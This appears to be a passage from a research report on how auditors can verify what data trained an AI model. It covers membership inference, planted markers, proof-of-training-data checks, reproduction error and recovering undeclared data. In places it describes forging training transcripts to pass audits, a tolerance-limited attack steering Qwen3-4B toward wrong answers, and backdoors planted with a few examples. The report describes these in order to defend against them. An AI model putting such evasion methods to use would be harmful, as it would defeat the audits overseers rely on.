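The model's loss alone can sometimes identify much of the training data. On the fashion photographs, it gave an AUC of 0.909 and detected 65.1 percent of the training pairs. On the medical images, its AUC was 0.528, which is close to guessing, so the gradient helped a great deal. A false-positive rate of 5 percent is also high for an accusation, since the test would wrongly flag one in 20 unused pairs.

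### Which candidates explain the weights?

The searches that recover photographs from small classifiers rely on an equation that expresses the final weights as a weighted sum of gradients from images near the decision boundary. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar equation to test real candidate images instead of searching for pixels. It computes each candidate's gradient and solves for the coefficients for the gradients that best reproduce the model's weights. An image with a large coefficient was probably in the training set.

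In the earlier one-neuron network, the weights were (3, 4, 5) and the only training example was (3, 4). Suppose the pool contains that example, whose gradient is (15, 20, 25), and an unused one, (5, 0), whose gradient is (25, 0, 15). The only way to mix these gradients to get the weights is to take 0.2 of the first and none of the second, so the method identifies the right example. But if the pool contains only the invented points that fit the same weights, (7, 1) and (−1, 7), each gets a share of 0.1 and both look like training examples. This is why ImpMIA works best when the pool contains the whole training set, though Golbari and colleagues report that it stays competitive with other tests when the pool covers only a tenth of it.

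ImpMIA was tested on ResNet-18 classifiers, each trained for 400 passes over 25,000 images. The candidate pool held 80,000 images, including all the training images. The table compares ImpMIA with a test that uses only the size of each image's gradient.

| Dataset | ImpMIA: AUC | ImpMIA: detected at 0.01% false positives | Gradient size: AUC | Gradient size: detected at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
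| CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 2.76% | 0.81 | 0.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 14.86% | 0.93 | 0.10% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.87 | 5.32% | 0.85 | 0.09% |

On CIFAR-10 the two tests have the same AUC, but ImpMIA detects 25 times as many training images at the strict error rate. It finds about 690 of the 25,000 training images and wrongly flags five or six of the 55,000 unused images.

Most of the unused images came from a different dataset than the training images, which could make them easier to reject. But in a test on CINIC-10, where all the candidates came from the same source, ImpMIA still detected 3.67 percent. Another method, LiRA, detected 7.59 percent in that test, but it required training 256 comparison models with the same settings as the original, which would be far too expensive for a large language model.

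### Which examples leave a trace?

Some documents may change the weights so little that no test could detect them. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, propose a score for this, which the developer computes during training. It isn't a membership test, because the developer already knows that every example it scores is in the data. For an example with gradient g, the score at each step is

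gᵀ S⁻¹ g

The matrix S is the sum of hhᵀ over the gradients h of the other examples in the batch, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The score is high when g points in a direction that the other gradients don't cover.

Suppose the other gradients are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the constant is 1. Then S has 19 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A gradient of (3, 0) scores 9 ÷ 19, or about 0.47, while a gradient of (0, 3) scores 9. The second scores higher, even though both have the same length, because the other examples could account for the first one's effect on the weights but not the second's.

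Abdelghafar and colleagues show that the sum of an example's scores over training is an upper limit on how much the final weights can reveal about whether the example was used for training. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and batch gradients that roughly follow a normal distribution. On GPT-2, computing the scores lengthened a training step from 0.53 to 0.59 seconds.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 surprising false claims, such as one about spaghetti growing in underwater caves. Given the first 12 tokens of each, the model completed all 20 of the highest-scoring sentences word for word. In two random samples of 20, it completed five and nine. They report no false-positive rates because the experiment included no sentences from outside the training data.

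An auditor with these scores would know which documents a membership test has some chance of detecting. For a low-scoring document, a negative result would be weak evidence that the document wasn't used. But the developer would have to supply the scores, and could leave out any document it didn't want to admit using.

### Tests that don't look at the model

If every training text in an experiment dates from before 2017 and every outside text from after 2023, a membership test may separate them by picking up on recent events rather than by detecting which texts were used in training. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran membership tests on language models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on a public collection called the Pile. In most settings, the tests barely beat guessing. Duan and colleagues traced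 the apparent success of earlier tests to differences such as the dates of the texts.

Differences in subject can have the same effect. In one experiment by Mancera and colleagues, BERT was trained on AG News stories and the auditor had 750 texts in each group. The AUC was 0.74 when the outside texts were also AG News stories, but 0.93 for the same model when they came from all six datasets.

*Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* (Gomez, 2026) measured the effect directly in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Gomez built a classifier that reads only the captions, without using the model, so it can't detect anything the model has memorised. Gomez compared it with several real tests, first on training and outside pairs from different datasets, and then on training and outside pairs from the same web crawl, processed the same way. In the second comparison, the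 model had gone through its 400 million training pairs 32 times.

| Test | Different datasets: AUC | Different datasets: detected at 1% false positives | Matched data: AUC | Matched data: detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only, no model | 0.984 | 96.0% | 0.501 | 0.98% |
| Similarity of image and caption | 0.759 | 7.6% | 0.511 | 1.07% |
| Classifier built from known outside pairs | 0.935 | 73.8% | 0.501 | 0.88% |
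| Loss and gradient size | 0.888 | 83.7% | 0.535 | 1.75% |

When the training and outside pairs came from different datasets, a test using only the captions had a higher AUC than any other test in the table. With matched data, every test fell close to chance, and only Gomez's test, based on loss and gradient size, stayed reliably above it. Even that test would flag about 470 of 27,000 training pairs and about 270 of 27,000 outside pairs.

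Gomez also explains why the similarity test fails at scale. Each pair's influence on the weights is proportional to the number of passes divided by the number of pairs, so it shrinks as pairs are added. As the training set grew from 4 million to 40 million and then 400 million pairs, the test's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.63 and then 0.51. The proof doesn't cover gradient tests. Gomez's test uses the gradient with respect to the model's embeddings rather than its weights, so a test on the full gradient might do better.

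GradAudit's results for MiniGPT-v2 suggest that gradients can show that a particular document was used. The image-caption pairs used in training and the pairs left out both came from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The method detected 21.5 percent of the training pairs while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. But COCO is tiny compared with a web crawl, so the result may not apply to an ordinary web page.

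Zhu and colleagues also used GradAudit on 810 captioned frames from Studio Ghibli films, and estimated that 56, 88 and 91 percent of them were in the training data of three models. They had no frames that were known to be unused, so they swapped captions between frames and treated these mismatched pairs as the outside group. A model can match a caption to a picture without having trained on either, so the estimates could include correctly captioned frames that the model never trained on. When the researchers checked this on BLIP-ITM, the method partly separated unseen pairs with the right captions from mismatched ones, with an AUC of 0.61. The Ghibli estimates are therefore weak evidence that the developers used the films. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), who audited medical image-and-text benchmarks, similarly advise against relying on a relative membership score without an outside baseline.

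*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership inference tests often flag unused examples that closely resemble a training example. In court, a developer could discredit an auditor by showing that the test also flags similar documents the developer never used.

### The comparison nobody can run

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that no membership test on an ordinary document can prove that a large commercial model trained on it. A proof would require knowing the test's false-positive rate, which is the chance that it would have flagged the document if the developer had trained the model without it. To measure that rate, the auditor would have to train the model without the document many times. But the auditor doesn't know the rest of the training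 data and could hardly afford even one run.

Auditors usually estimate a test's false positive rate by counting how often it flags other documents that the model can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this estimate is badly wrong. Suppose half of all training runs without the disputed document would, by chance, produce a model that fits it well, but none would produce a model that fits any of the comparison documents well. The auditor would find no false positives among the comparison documents, although the true rate for the disputed document is 50 percent.

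Choosing better comparison documents doesn't fully solve this. Documents written after the model was trained differ in date from the one being tested. If that document is an article, its unpublished drafts are closer in date and subject, but other sites may have quoted the published version. A model trained on those sites might fit the published version better than the drafts, even if the developer never collected the article.

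The argument is convincing for large models, but a short fine-tuning run may be an exception. If the developer provides the rest of the data and the settings, the auditor can repeat the run without the disputed document. If the test produced no false positives in 300 such runs, the auditor could be about 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate was below 1 percent. Some of the runs that Xia and colleagues audited took only 200 steps, so repeating one 300 times might be feasible.

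### Planting a marker in advance

A document's owner can avoid the problem by adding something random before publishing. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a news site gives each article a random nine-digit identifier. An auditor later computes the model's loss on the article's real identifier and on all the other possible ones, then ranks them. If the model never trained on the real identifier, it is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. The chance of a false positive is therefore at most

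k ÷ the number of possible identifiers

where k is the lowest rank that counts as a detection. With a billion possible identifiers, one that the model never saw would rank in the top 1,000 at most once in a million times. The auditor can also estimate the rank from a random sample instead of computing a billion losses.

This calculation doesn't require training any other models, because the randomness comes from the owner's choice of identifier. Zhang and colleagues rank by loss, but their proof doesn't depend on which score the auditor uses. An auditor could instead choose in advance to rank identifiers by the size or direction of their gradients. If gradients reveal more than the loss does, this ranking would detect more markers without raising the limit on false positives.

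The owner must be able to prove that they drew the identifier at random before the developer collected the data. Otherwise, the owner could look for a number to which the model already assigns a high probability and claim to have used it. Leaving a sealed record of the identifier with an independent party would help. If another site copied the article along with its identifier, the developer may have collected the article there, so the test can't show which site it came from.

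Markers can't help with books already in circulation, and a developer who knows about the markers could delete them. A marker may also leave no detectable trace if the model sees it only once, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the document wasn't used. Unusual text may be easier to detect, though. In Abdelghafar and colleagues' two random samples, 11 of the 14 sentences that GPT-2 could complete were false claims, although half of all the sentences in the samples were true.

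Zhang and colleagues also accept two other kinds of evidence. An owner can spread a hidden pattern, called a *watermark*, through the data for a later test to detect. Or an auditor can get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which needs no preparation by the owner.

### One suspect or a million

Suppose an auditor tests a million documents, of which the developer used 1 percent. The test detects half of the used documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It therefore flags 5,000 of the 10,000 used documents and 9,900 of the 990,000 unused ones, so about two-thirds of the documents it flags were not used.

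The next table makes the same calculation with detection rates from the experiments, assuming that they would carry over to a million new candidates.

| Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct hits | False hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50% | 1% | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| GradAudit, fashion photographs | 66.8% | 5% | 6,680 | 49,500 |
| GradAudit, MiniGPT-v2 | 21.5% | 5% | 2,150 | 49,500 |
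| Gomez's test, matched data | 1.75% | 1% | 175 | 9,900 |
| ImpMIA, CIFAR-10 | 2.76% | 0.01% | 276 | 99 |

Only ImpMIA would produce more correct hits than false ones, and it would miss 97 percent of the data the developer used. A test that detects half of the used documents would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 20,000 for 99 percent of its accusations to be right.

The same test is much more useful when the auditor already has good reason to suspect a particular document. If the auditor estimates from a download log that there is a 50 percent chance the developer used the document, a positive result from the test in the first row raises that to 98 percent. But this assumes that the 1 percent false-positive rate applies to that document, and an auditor has no reliable way to check this for an ordinary document and a large model.

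## Can an auditor check that the declared data produced the model?

If a developer hands over its whole dataset, the auditor no longer has to test documents one at a time, but does have to check whether the model came from that dataset. The final weights aren't enough to establish this. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same weights. The path that training took distinguishes one dataset from the other, so the auditor needs a record of the run.

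A *training transcript* is a record of this kind. It contains the data, the order in which the model saw it, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a developer could submit one as a *proof of learning*, to show that it had done the work of training a model and therefore owned it. That proof only has to stop cheats who use less computing than honest training would. Choi and colleagues want a stricter *proof of training data*. A developer with something to hide might use far more computing than the original run did, so the tests for this proof have to work even against a developer who uses any feasible amount.

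The simplest test would be to repeat the whole training run. But Choi and colleagues note that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. They propose tests that need less computing power, and describe them as heuristics that don't amount to a proof.

### Tying the run to its data

In the taxi example, the developer could invent a ride that fitted the weights because it already knew the weights before and after the step. Choi and colleagues block this by making the starting weights and the data order depend on the data itself. The developer first computes a *hash* of each example, a short string that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the example changes. It then joins the hashes together and hashes the result:

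seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is the hash function, each d is an example, and r is a number the developer picks so that it can train more than once on the same data. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the model's starting weights and a shuffled order for the examples. The developer holds the last examples in that order out of training as the *validation set*.

An auditor with the data can recompute the seed. Swapping even one example in the declaration changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the other examples, so the checkpoints no longer match the declaration. The developer also can't design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix the examples before it knows the weights. Choi and colleagues know of no way to design data that would work whatever the weights were, but they don't rule it out.

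The scheme relies on different starting weights leading to different final weights. It would be of little use for the taxi model, whose weights end up at 2.8 and 0.6 wherever they start. Large neural networks have many possible sets of final weights, and Choi and colleagues argue informally that a developer would need an infeasible number of attempts to reach a particular one.

### Memorization between checkpoints

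The auditor still has to check that the developer followed the declared order. A language model fits the text it has just trained on slightly better than other text, and this advantage fades as training goes on. Choi and colleagues measure it for an example d at a checkpoint W:

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

Suppose the average validation loss is 3.50 at one checkpoint and 3.48 at the next, while the loss on a passage the model trains on between them falls from 3.49 to 3.40. The passage's score, which is the average validation loss minus the passage's own loss, rises from 0.01 to 0.08. The score then drifts back down as the model trains on other text. The average score for the text declared as training data between two checkpoints should therefore peak at the second one.

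The GPT-2 run had 18 segments of 1,000 steps each, and every segment's score peaked where it should. When Choi and colleagues tested the same checkpoints against a different data order, the pattern disappeared. They also tested published checkpoints of three models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights from Pythia, a family of openly documented language models. The effect was clearer in the larger models. It faded towards the end of training in the smallest but remained clear in the last checkpoints of the largest.

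Most individual passages show the effect, so the auditor can work with a small sample. If the declared order were false, each sampled passage would have an even chance of showing a larger score jump than the median training passage. The probability that at least 65 out of 100 would do so is about 0.2 percent.

A related test estimates how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. The auditor sets a threshold at the jump in score that a tenth of validation passages fall below. Skipped passages should behave like validation passages, so if the developer skipped half of the declared data, at least 5 percent of the declared passages would fall below the threshold. If only 1 percent do, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of the data. On GPT-2, an auditor could use this estimate to distinguish honest segments from segments missing as little as 5 percent of the data. The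 test also worked on the two larger Pythia models, but not on the smallest.

Choi and colleagues sampled 1 percent of the data and put the cost at 1.3 percent of the original training run. The auditor computes four sets of losses, each on a sample of that size, and computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step:

4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%

This doesn't include repeating any of the training. The auditor also has to do that, because a memorization test can't detect text the auditor doesn't have.

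### Repeating a stretch of training

In *re-execution*, the auditor loads a checkpoint, trains on the declared data up to the next one, and compares the two sets of weights. Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch as

distance between the recomputed and reported weights ÷ average distance that the two moved

When the taxi developer declared only the 3-kilometre ride, the auditor got (1.24, 2.08) instead of (1.11, 2.02). The distance between these is about 0.14. Dividing it by 0.18, the distance the weights moved on average, gives a mismatch of about 0.79. An honest repeat would give a value close to zero.

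To test whether this would expose undeclared data, Choi and colleagues altered one segment of the GPT-2 run, adding 50 percent more web text in one version and 5 percent computer code from GitHub in another. The memorization test did not detect the extra data, because the model had still trained on all the declared text. Re-execution did detect it, because the recomputed weights were further from the reported ones than in honest repeats. The weights had also moved unusually far in the altered segment. Re-execution gave a similar result on the smallest Pythia model, with about 3 percent extra data in one segment.

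Five percent of a GPT-2 segment is about 25 million tokens, or roughly 190 novels, so the experiment doesn't show that re-execution would reveal a single book. Choi and colleagues say their protocol misses small additions and therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors.

Re-execution also takes a lot of compute. Repeating one of the 18 segments takes more than 5 percent of the compute used in the original run, so the auditor has to choose which to repeat. If the developer spread extra data across much of the run, repeating a few random segments should reveal it. If it put a lot of extra data in one place, the weights would change unusually sharply there. But a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could escape both checks.

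The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Those attempts don't exist before training starts, so the developer can't compute a seed from them. To keep the data, code and weights confidential, Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and giving the auditor only hashes the rest of the time.

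The auditor also needs hardware that can repeat a segment. If that is too expensive, the auditor could ask the developer to repeat the segment and save checkpoints closer together. The auditor would then pick one of the resulting shorter segments and ask again, until the segment was short enough to check independently.

### How closely should the weights match?

Even when training is repeated honestly, the weights rarely match exactly, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If results are rounded to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics cards add many numbers at once. Training software often measures the speed of several ways of doing this and uses the fastest, so the order can vary even on the same card. The resulting difference in the weights is called the *reproduction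 error*.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this error on four small models. They repeated individual training steps ten times and recorded the largest distance from the original weights. With 32-bit numbers, the error never exceeded about one millionth. The number of weights and the batch size made little difference, but lower precision made the errors much larger. The table gives the largest errors, in millionths, for two 16-bit formats.

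| Model | Weights | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 1,601 | 4.2 | 122 |
| Handwritten digits | 61,706 | 9.0 | 66 |
| Film reviews (transformer) | 657,758 | 47.4 | Not reported |
| Small colour photographs | 5,742,986 | 73.5 | 597 |

Changing the hardware also increased the error. For the digit classifier at 32-bit precision, the error was about 10⁻⁸ when the same card repeated the step and 10⁻⁷ when a different card did. With the software set to use a fixed order, repeats on the same card matched exactly, but the error between cards rose to 10⁻⁶. An auditor who had only one type of card and set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest developer who had used the other type.

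Suliman and colleagues then looked at false transcripts, in which other examples with a similar gradient replace the real ones. When every example in the batch was replaced, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error with 32-bit numbers or float16, and about 100 times with bfloat16. An auditor who had measured the honest error on suitable hardware would easily notice a mismatch that large.

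A single false example is harder to detect because the rest of the batch is genuine. At 32-bit precision, with one example in 2,000 replaced, the mismatch ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error. With bfloat16 and one example in 100 replaced, the mismatch was sometimes no larger than the honest error. This is a serious weakness because many developers train language models in bfloat16.

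The replacements that came closest to passing were for examples the model already fitted well. Such examples have small gradients, so they barely affect the step. But the same example may have had a much larger gradient earlier in training, and if the developer went through the data many times, the false transcript would have to pass every time the example appeared. Repetition gives less protection for a language model's pretraining data, which the developer may use only once.

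Better methods might produce closer matches. For fully connected classifiers, Suliman and colleagues prove that two different single examples can't have the same gradient, but that whole batches can. Exact substitutes for a batch are certain to exist if

d × b > w × (d + b)

where d is the number of inputs per example, b is the number of examples and w is the number of neurons in the first layer. For 32 images of 784 pixels, the left side is 25,088. With 8 neurons the right side is 6,528, so substitutes exist. With 100 neurons it is 81,600, and the theorem no longer guarantees any. The condition can hold only if the layer has fewer neurons than the batch has examples.

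These substitutes may contain impossible values, such as pixels darker than black. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid batch is computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) instead derives limits on the size of the set of possible substitutes. Its analysis of batches assumes smooth functions, which excludes ReLU networks.

### The case for zero tolerance

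An auditor who accepts only exact matches can use a test from *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023). The paper gives conditions under which no other set of training examples could have produced a given step. The auditor can check these conditions quickly on a real checkpoint, and they held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. Baluta has presented the test as a way to resolve copyright lawsuits over training data.

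According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta's team argues that a training step is a fixed calculation. An auditor with the original random seeds, software and hardware should get exactly the same weights, so any difference, however small, points to cheating.

Suliman and colleagues accept that this works when the original hardware is available, and that it may be necessary for high-stakes uses such as medical models. They consider it unrealistic as a general rule because an auditor with different hardware would reject honest developers. They also point out that the proof rules out existing methods, which take substitutes from a fixed dataset, but doesn't settle whether invented examples could match exactly.

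The objection about hardware holds for ordinary training software. It would be much weaker if different machines could produce identical results, and several teams have worked on making that possible.

### Getting different machines to agree

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, compute each layer's output with 64-bit numbers and then round it to 32 bits. Different machines' results differ only in the last few digits, so rounding removes most of the differences. But sometimes two machines' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If they were rounding to whole numbers, one machine might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while the other got 2.5001 and rounded up to 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor uses the log to round them the same way.

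With this method, three types of NVIDIA card produced identical weights throughout the full training of an image classifier with 23 million weights and the fine-tuning of a GPT-2 model. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's repeat took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Once an honest rerun reproduces the weights exactly, the two sides can compare hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes at the halfway point, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run of 18,000 steps, about 15 comparisons would find the first disputed step, and a judge could repeat that step to see who was right. However, the auditor has to repeat the whole run first, which is realistic for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining.

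The rounding log can also become very large. For GPT-2, it took up 18 megabytes per step with only 512 tokens in each batch. If it grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the log for Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take up more than 300 terabytes, compared with 9 terabytes for a log of every averaged gradient from that run. Srivastava and colleagues also haven't adapted the method to training spread across many machines.

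Gensyn's run needed no such log. Donaghy and colleagues wrote software that makes every machine do the same arithmetic in the same order, which slows training somewhat. It computes each random number from the seed and a fixed position, so the result doesn't depend on how the hardware divides the work. The data order doesn't depend on the number of machines either. Anyone can therefore repeat a single step of the cluster's run on one ordinary computer and get the same bits. Repeating all 80,957 steps would be too much for one machine, so Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing them among many independent auditors.

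With exact matching, even one undeclared example in a checked step would normally change the result. Donaghy and colleagues consider exact matching essential, because a check with a tolerance could miss the few examples needed to plant a backdoor. However, a developer has to adopt the software before training starts, so auditors can't use it on models that already exist.

Other teams are extending exact matching to new settings, including identical training in a 4-bit format (*CertiSum*, 2026) and reinforcement learning (*Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, 2026). The second paper also cites an October 2026 NVIDIA post on repeatable pretraining at scale.

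### Measuring the honest difference

For developers who use ordinary software, the auditor needs a better way to set the tolerance. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measure how much honest runs differ before the audit begins. Their system is for a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model. It works as follows:

1. Before the job starts, the client or a third party runs a short stretch of the training on several types of graphics card and records how much the gradients differ.
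2. The company trains the model and commits to its checkpoints by publishing a hash of them, so that it can't change them later.
3. A random draw selects some intervals between checkpoints, and a committee of auditors repeats them.
4. For each interval, the auditors compute two gradients on the same batch, one with their own final weights and one with the company's.
5. They reject the interval if the gradients differ by more than the limit.

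Su and colleagues compare gradients because some update rules shrink the effect of a deviation on the weights. They set separate limits for the median difference, the 90th percentile and about 20 other points in the distribution, because a single total distance could hide a large deviation in a few entries. In most tests they set these limits at three times the largest differences they had seen in honest runs.

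They calibrated the limits on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. Even without the threefold margin, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest steps. When they reused limits from one setting in another and applied the margin, the highest false rejection rate was 1.1 percent, which occurred when the dataset changed.

The auditors detected every deviation in the main tests in the intervals they repeated, including skipping a tenth of a batch, reusing an old gradient and secretly training at lower precision. Changing one input token to Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, produced gradient differences roughly 700 times the limit on average. A limit can therefore be loose enough to allow for ordinary hardware differences and still reveal a tiny change in the data, at least when the auditor repeats one step at a time.

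Su and colleagues also tested an attack by a company that knows the limits and pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as those limits allow. The attack changed 86 percent of the targeted answers from Qwen3-4B with no checks, 86 percent under a memorization test based on Choi and colleagues' work, and none under OVIG. This isn't a fair test of Choi and colleagues' full protocol, because it left out re-execution. A limit on the total distance between weights also blocked the attack when the auditors repeated single steps, but it had no effect when they repeated intervals of 2,000 steps, where OVIG still blocked the attack.

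Longer intervals between checkpoints save storage. In a planned run of a million steps that trains 25 million of the model's weights, keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step shrinks the evidence from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes. If five auditors each repeat 5 percent of the intervals, the whole system adds 14.3 percent to the computing required, not counting the calibration.

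But at that rate, an auditor looking for one altered interval has only a 5 percent chance of selecting it. Su and colleagues make up for this with a deposit that the company loses if it fails the audit. In their example, a deposit of about $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable, because the company would gain little from it. If hiding some data were worth $1 million to the company, their formula would require a deposit of about $21 million. The system also gives auditors access to the training data, and it doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's running averages.

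### How many segments should the auditor repeat?

If gradient statistics alone could reveal a false transcript, the auditor might not have to repeat any training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *SciCheck* on three types of small network with up to 500,000 weights. The developer reports a few statistics for every step, such as the gradient's length and the share of its entries that are positive. The auditor compares these with the same statistics from a separate run of the same procedure, and also repeats ten random segments of 50 steps each.

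The statistics could expose crude tampering, such as flipping the signs of many gradient entries, but not runs in which the developer had skipped part of the training and made up the record. The best statistical detector ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Most of the detection came from the repeated segments, which suggests that an auditor shouldn't rely on gradient summaries that the developer supplies.

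The chance of catching a fabricated run depends on how many segments the auditor repeats. If a share s of the run is false and the auditor picks k segments at random, the chance that the run passes is at most

(1 − s)ᵏ

This assumes that any false segment fails when the auditor repeats it. The table compares the formula with the results for ten segments.

| Share of the run that was false | Highest expected pass rate | Runs that passed |
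|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The highest pass rate came from a group of only 45 runs, and nearly all the passing runs passed because the random draw missed the false part. One passed because it contained a partly genuine segment and the tolerance was loose. The image classifiers needed a loose tolerance because their calculations varied from run to run.

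Nguyen and colleagues' method rejected every run with corrupted labels. It wrongly rejected 4.4 percent of honest runs for one of the three network types and none for the other two. They expect it to reject runs trained on undeclared data as well, but didn't test this directly. Repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because the auditor needs a full run for comparison.

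The developer must also commit to the whole run before learning which segments the auditor will choose. The segments must form one continuous run that ends in the submitted model, or the developer could submit genuine segments from a different model. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) check this by recording a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, then repeating a random sample of updates. In a test on a language model with about 2 billion weights, this made training take at most 1.19 times as long.

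Random sampling works well against large-scale cheating. 29 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching a developer who falsified a tenth of the run, however long the run is, according to Nguyen and colleagues' formula. But if a developer altered only one of the 80,957 steps in a run like Gensyn's, 29 checks would have about a 0.04 percent chance of finding it. The auditors would have to repeat 95 percent of the run to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

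## Can an auditor find data the developer did not declare?

A developer that trained on pirated novels could leave them out of the dataset it gives the auditor. Neither membership tests nor the memorization test that Choi and colleagues propose can show that the declared dataset is complete. A membership test might find one of the novels, but only if the auditor suspects it was used and has a copy. The memorization test covers only the declared text.

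Letting people query the dataset doesn't solve this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that people with this access still can't verify that the developer never used their personal data. An auditor would need the training data to check the answers, and would again have to know that the developer had handed over all of it.

Gradient inversion doesn't require a suspect document or a declaration, but it fails on the gradient of a whole pretraining step. An auditor with a partial declaration could first remove the part of the gradient that the declared data explains, then try to invert the rest.

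### Subtracting the declared data

The auditor would re-execute a segment on the declared data and subtract the recomputed weights from the reported ones. Call the result the *remainder*.

Suppose the taxi developer trains one step on the 3-kilometre ride and a second on the 1-kilometre ride with two bags, but declares only the first. After the first step the weights are (1.24, 2.08). The model then estimates €5.40 for the second ride instead of €4, so the gradient is (2.8, 5.6) and the weights end at (1.212, 2.024). The auditor repeats only the declared step and gets (1.24, 2.08). Subtracting this from the final weights gives (−0.028, −0.056). Dividing by the learning rate and reversing the sign gives (2.8, 5.6), the hidden ride's gradient. Its 1-to-2 ratio shows that the ride had two bags for each kilometre.

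For plain gradient descent, the general rule is

reported weights − recomputed weights ≈ −learning rate × sum of the undeclared gradients

The rule is only approximate because undeclared data also affects the steps that come after it. If the developer had trained on the hidden ride first, the weights would have ended at (1.226, 2.042), and the remainder would have been (−0.014, −0.038), a ratio of about 1 to 2.7. The hidden ride would have moved the weights, changing the declared ride's gradient from (−24, −8) to (−24.6, −8.2). Over a thousand steps, such shifts could add up to a large error. If the developer mixed undeclared examples into the declared batches, the auditor would also need to know how many there were, because each extra example reduces the others' share of the average.

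Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a similar subtraction on images in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*. They studied *machine unlearning*, in which a developer removes an example's influence from a finished model, perhaps because the person in a photograph wants it deleted. They fine-tuned small image classifiers, removed one image's influence, and subtracted the new weights from the old ones. They used the difference as an estimate of that image's gradient and searched for an image whose gradient matched it.

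The search could reveal what the removed image looked like, even when the researchers removed it by retraining the model without it. Re-running training on an incomplete declaration is much the same experiment, because it also leaves out data the original model was trained on. But in the main test on CIFAR-10, the fine-tuning was a single pass over about 10,000 images, in roughly 80 steps, and only one image was missing. An auditor of a language model would usually have to check a longer segment of training, and far more data could be missing.

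### How much text can an auditor read from the remainder?

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, come closest to testing this on text. Their observer is an ordinary participant who receives the shared weights before and after a round of training. The participant works out the average gradient, subtracts their own contribution, and tries to recover everyone else's sentences from the remainder:

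1. Read off which tokens the others used from the embedding table's gradient.
2. Build candidate sentences from those tokens. The output layer's gradient gives clues about which token followed which beginning, and the language model favours fluent sentences.
3. Accept a candidate only if the gradients for several of its tokens appear in the remainder at about the same strength.
4. Subtract the accepted sentences and start again.

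They tested this on Pythia-160M, which has a hidden dimension of 768, the same as the smallest GPT-2. With 2,048 tokens in the remainder, they recovered 100 of 128 film-review sentences exactly. The first pass found 51 of them, and subtracting those allowed them to recover the other 49. With 8,192 tokens, about 11 times the hidden dimension, they recovered between 42 and 76 of 512 sentences, depending on the dataset. Recovery approached zero as the number of tokens rose further.

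The method goes beyond the span test's limit because it uses a wider layer of the model, and because the limit at that layer depends on the number of *different* tokens, so a token that appears a hundred times counts once.

The 5 percent of extra data in Choi and colleagues' altered segment amounts to about 25 million tokens, or 32,000 times GPT-2's hidden dimension. It would also contain far more distinct tokens than the 3,072 that the wider layer of a model this size can separate, so no method tested so far could recover the data exactly. Even with the weights from every step, an auditor would have to recover about 24,600 undeclared tokens per step, which is 32 times the hidden dimension.

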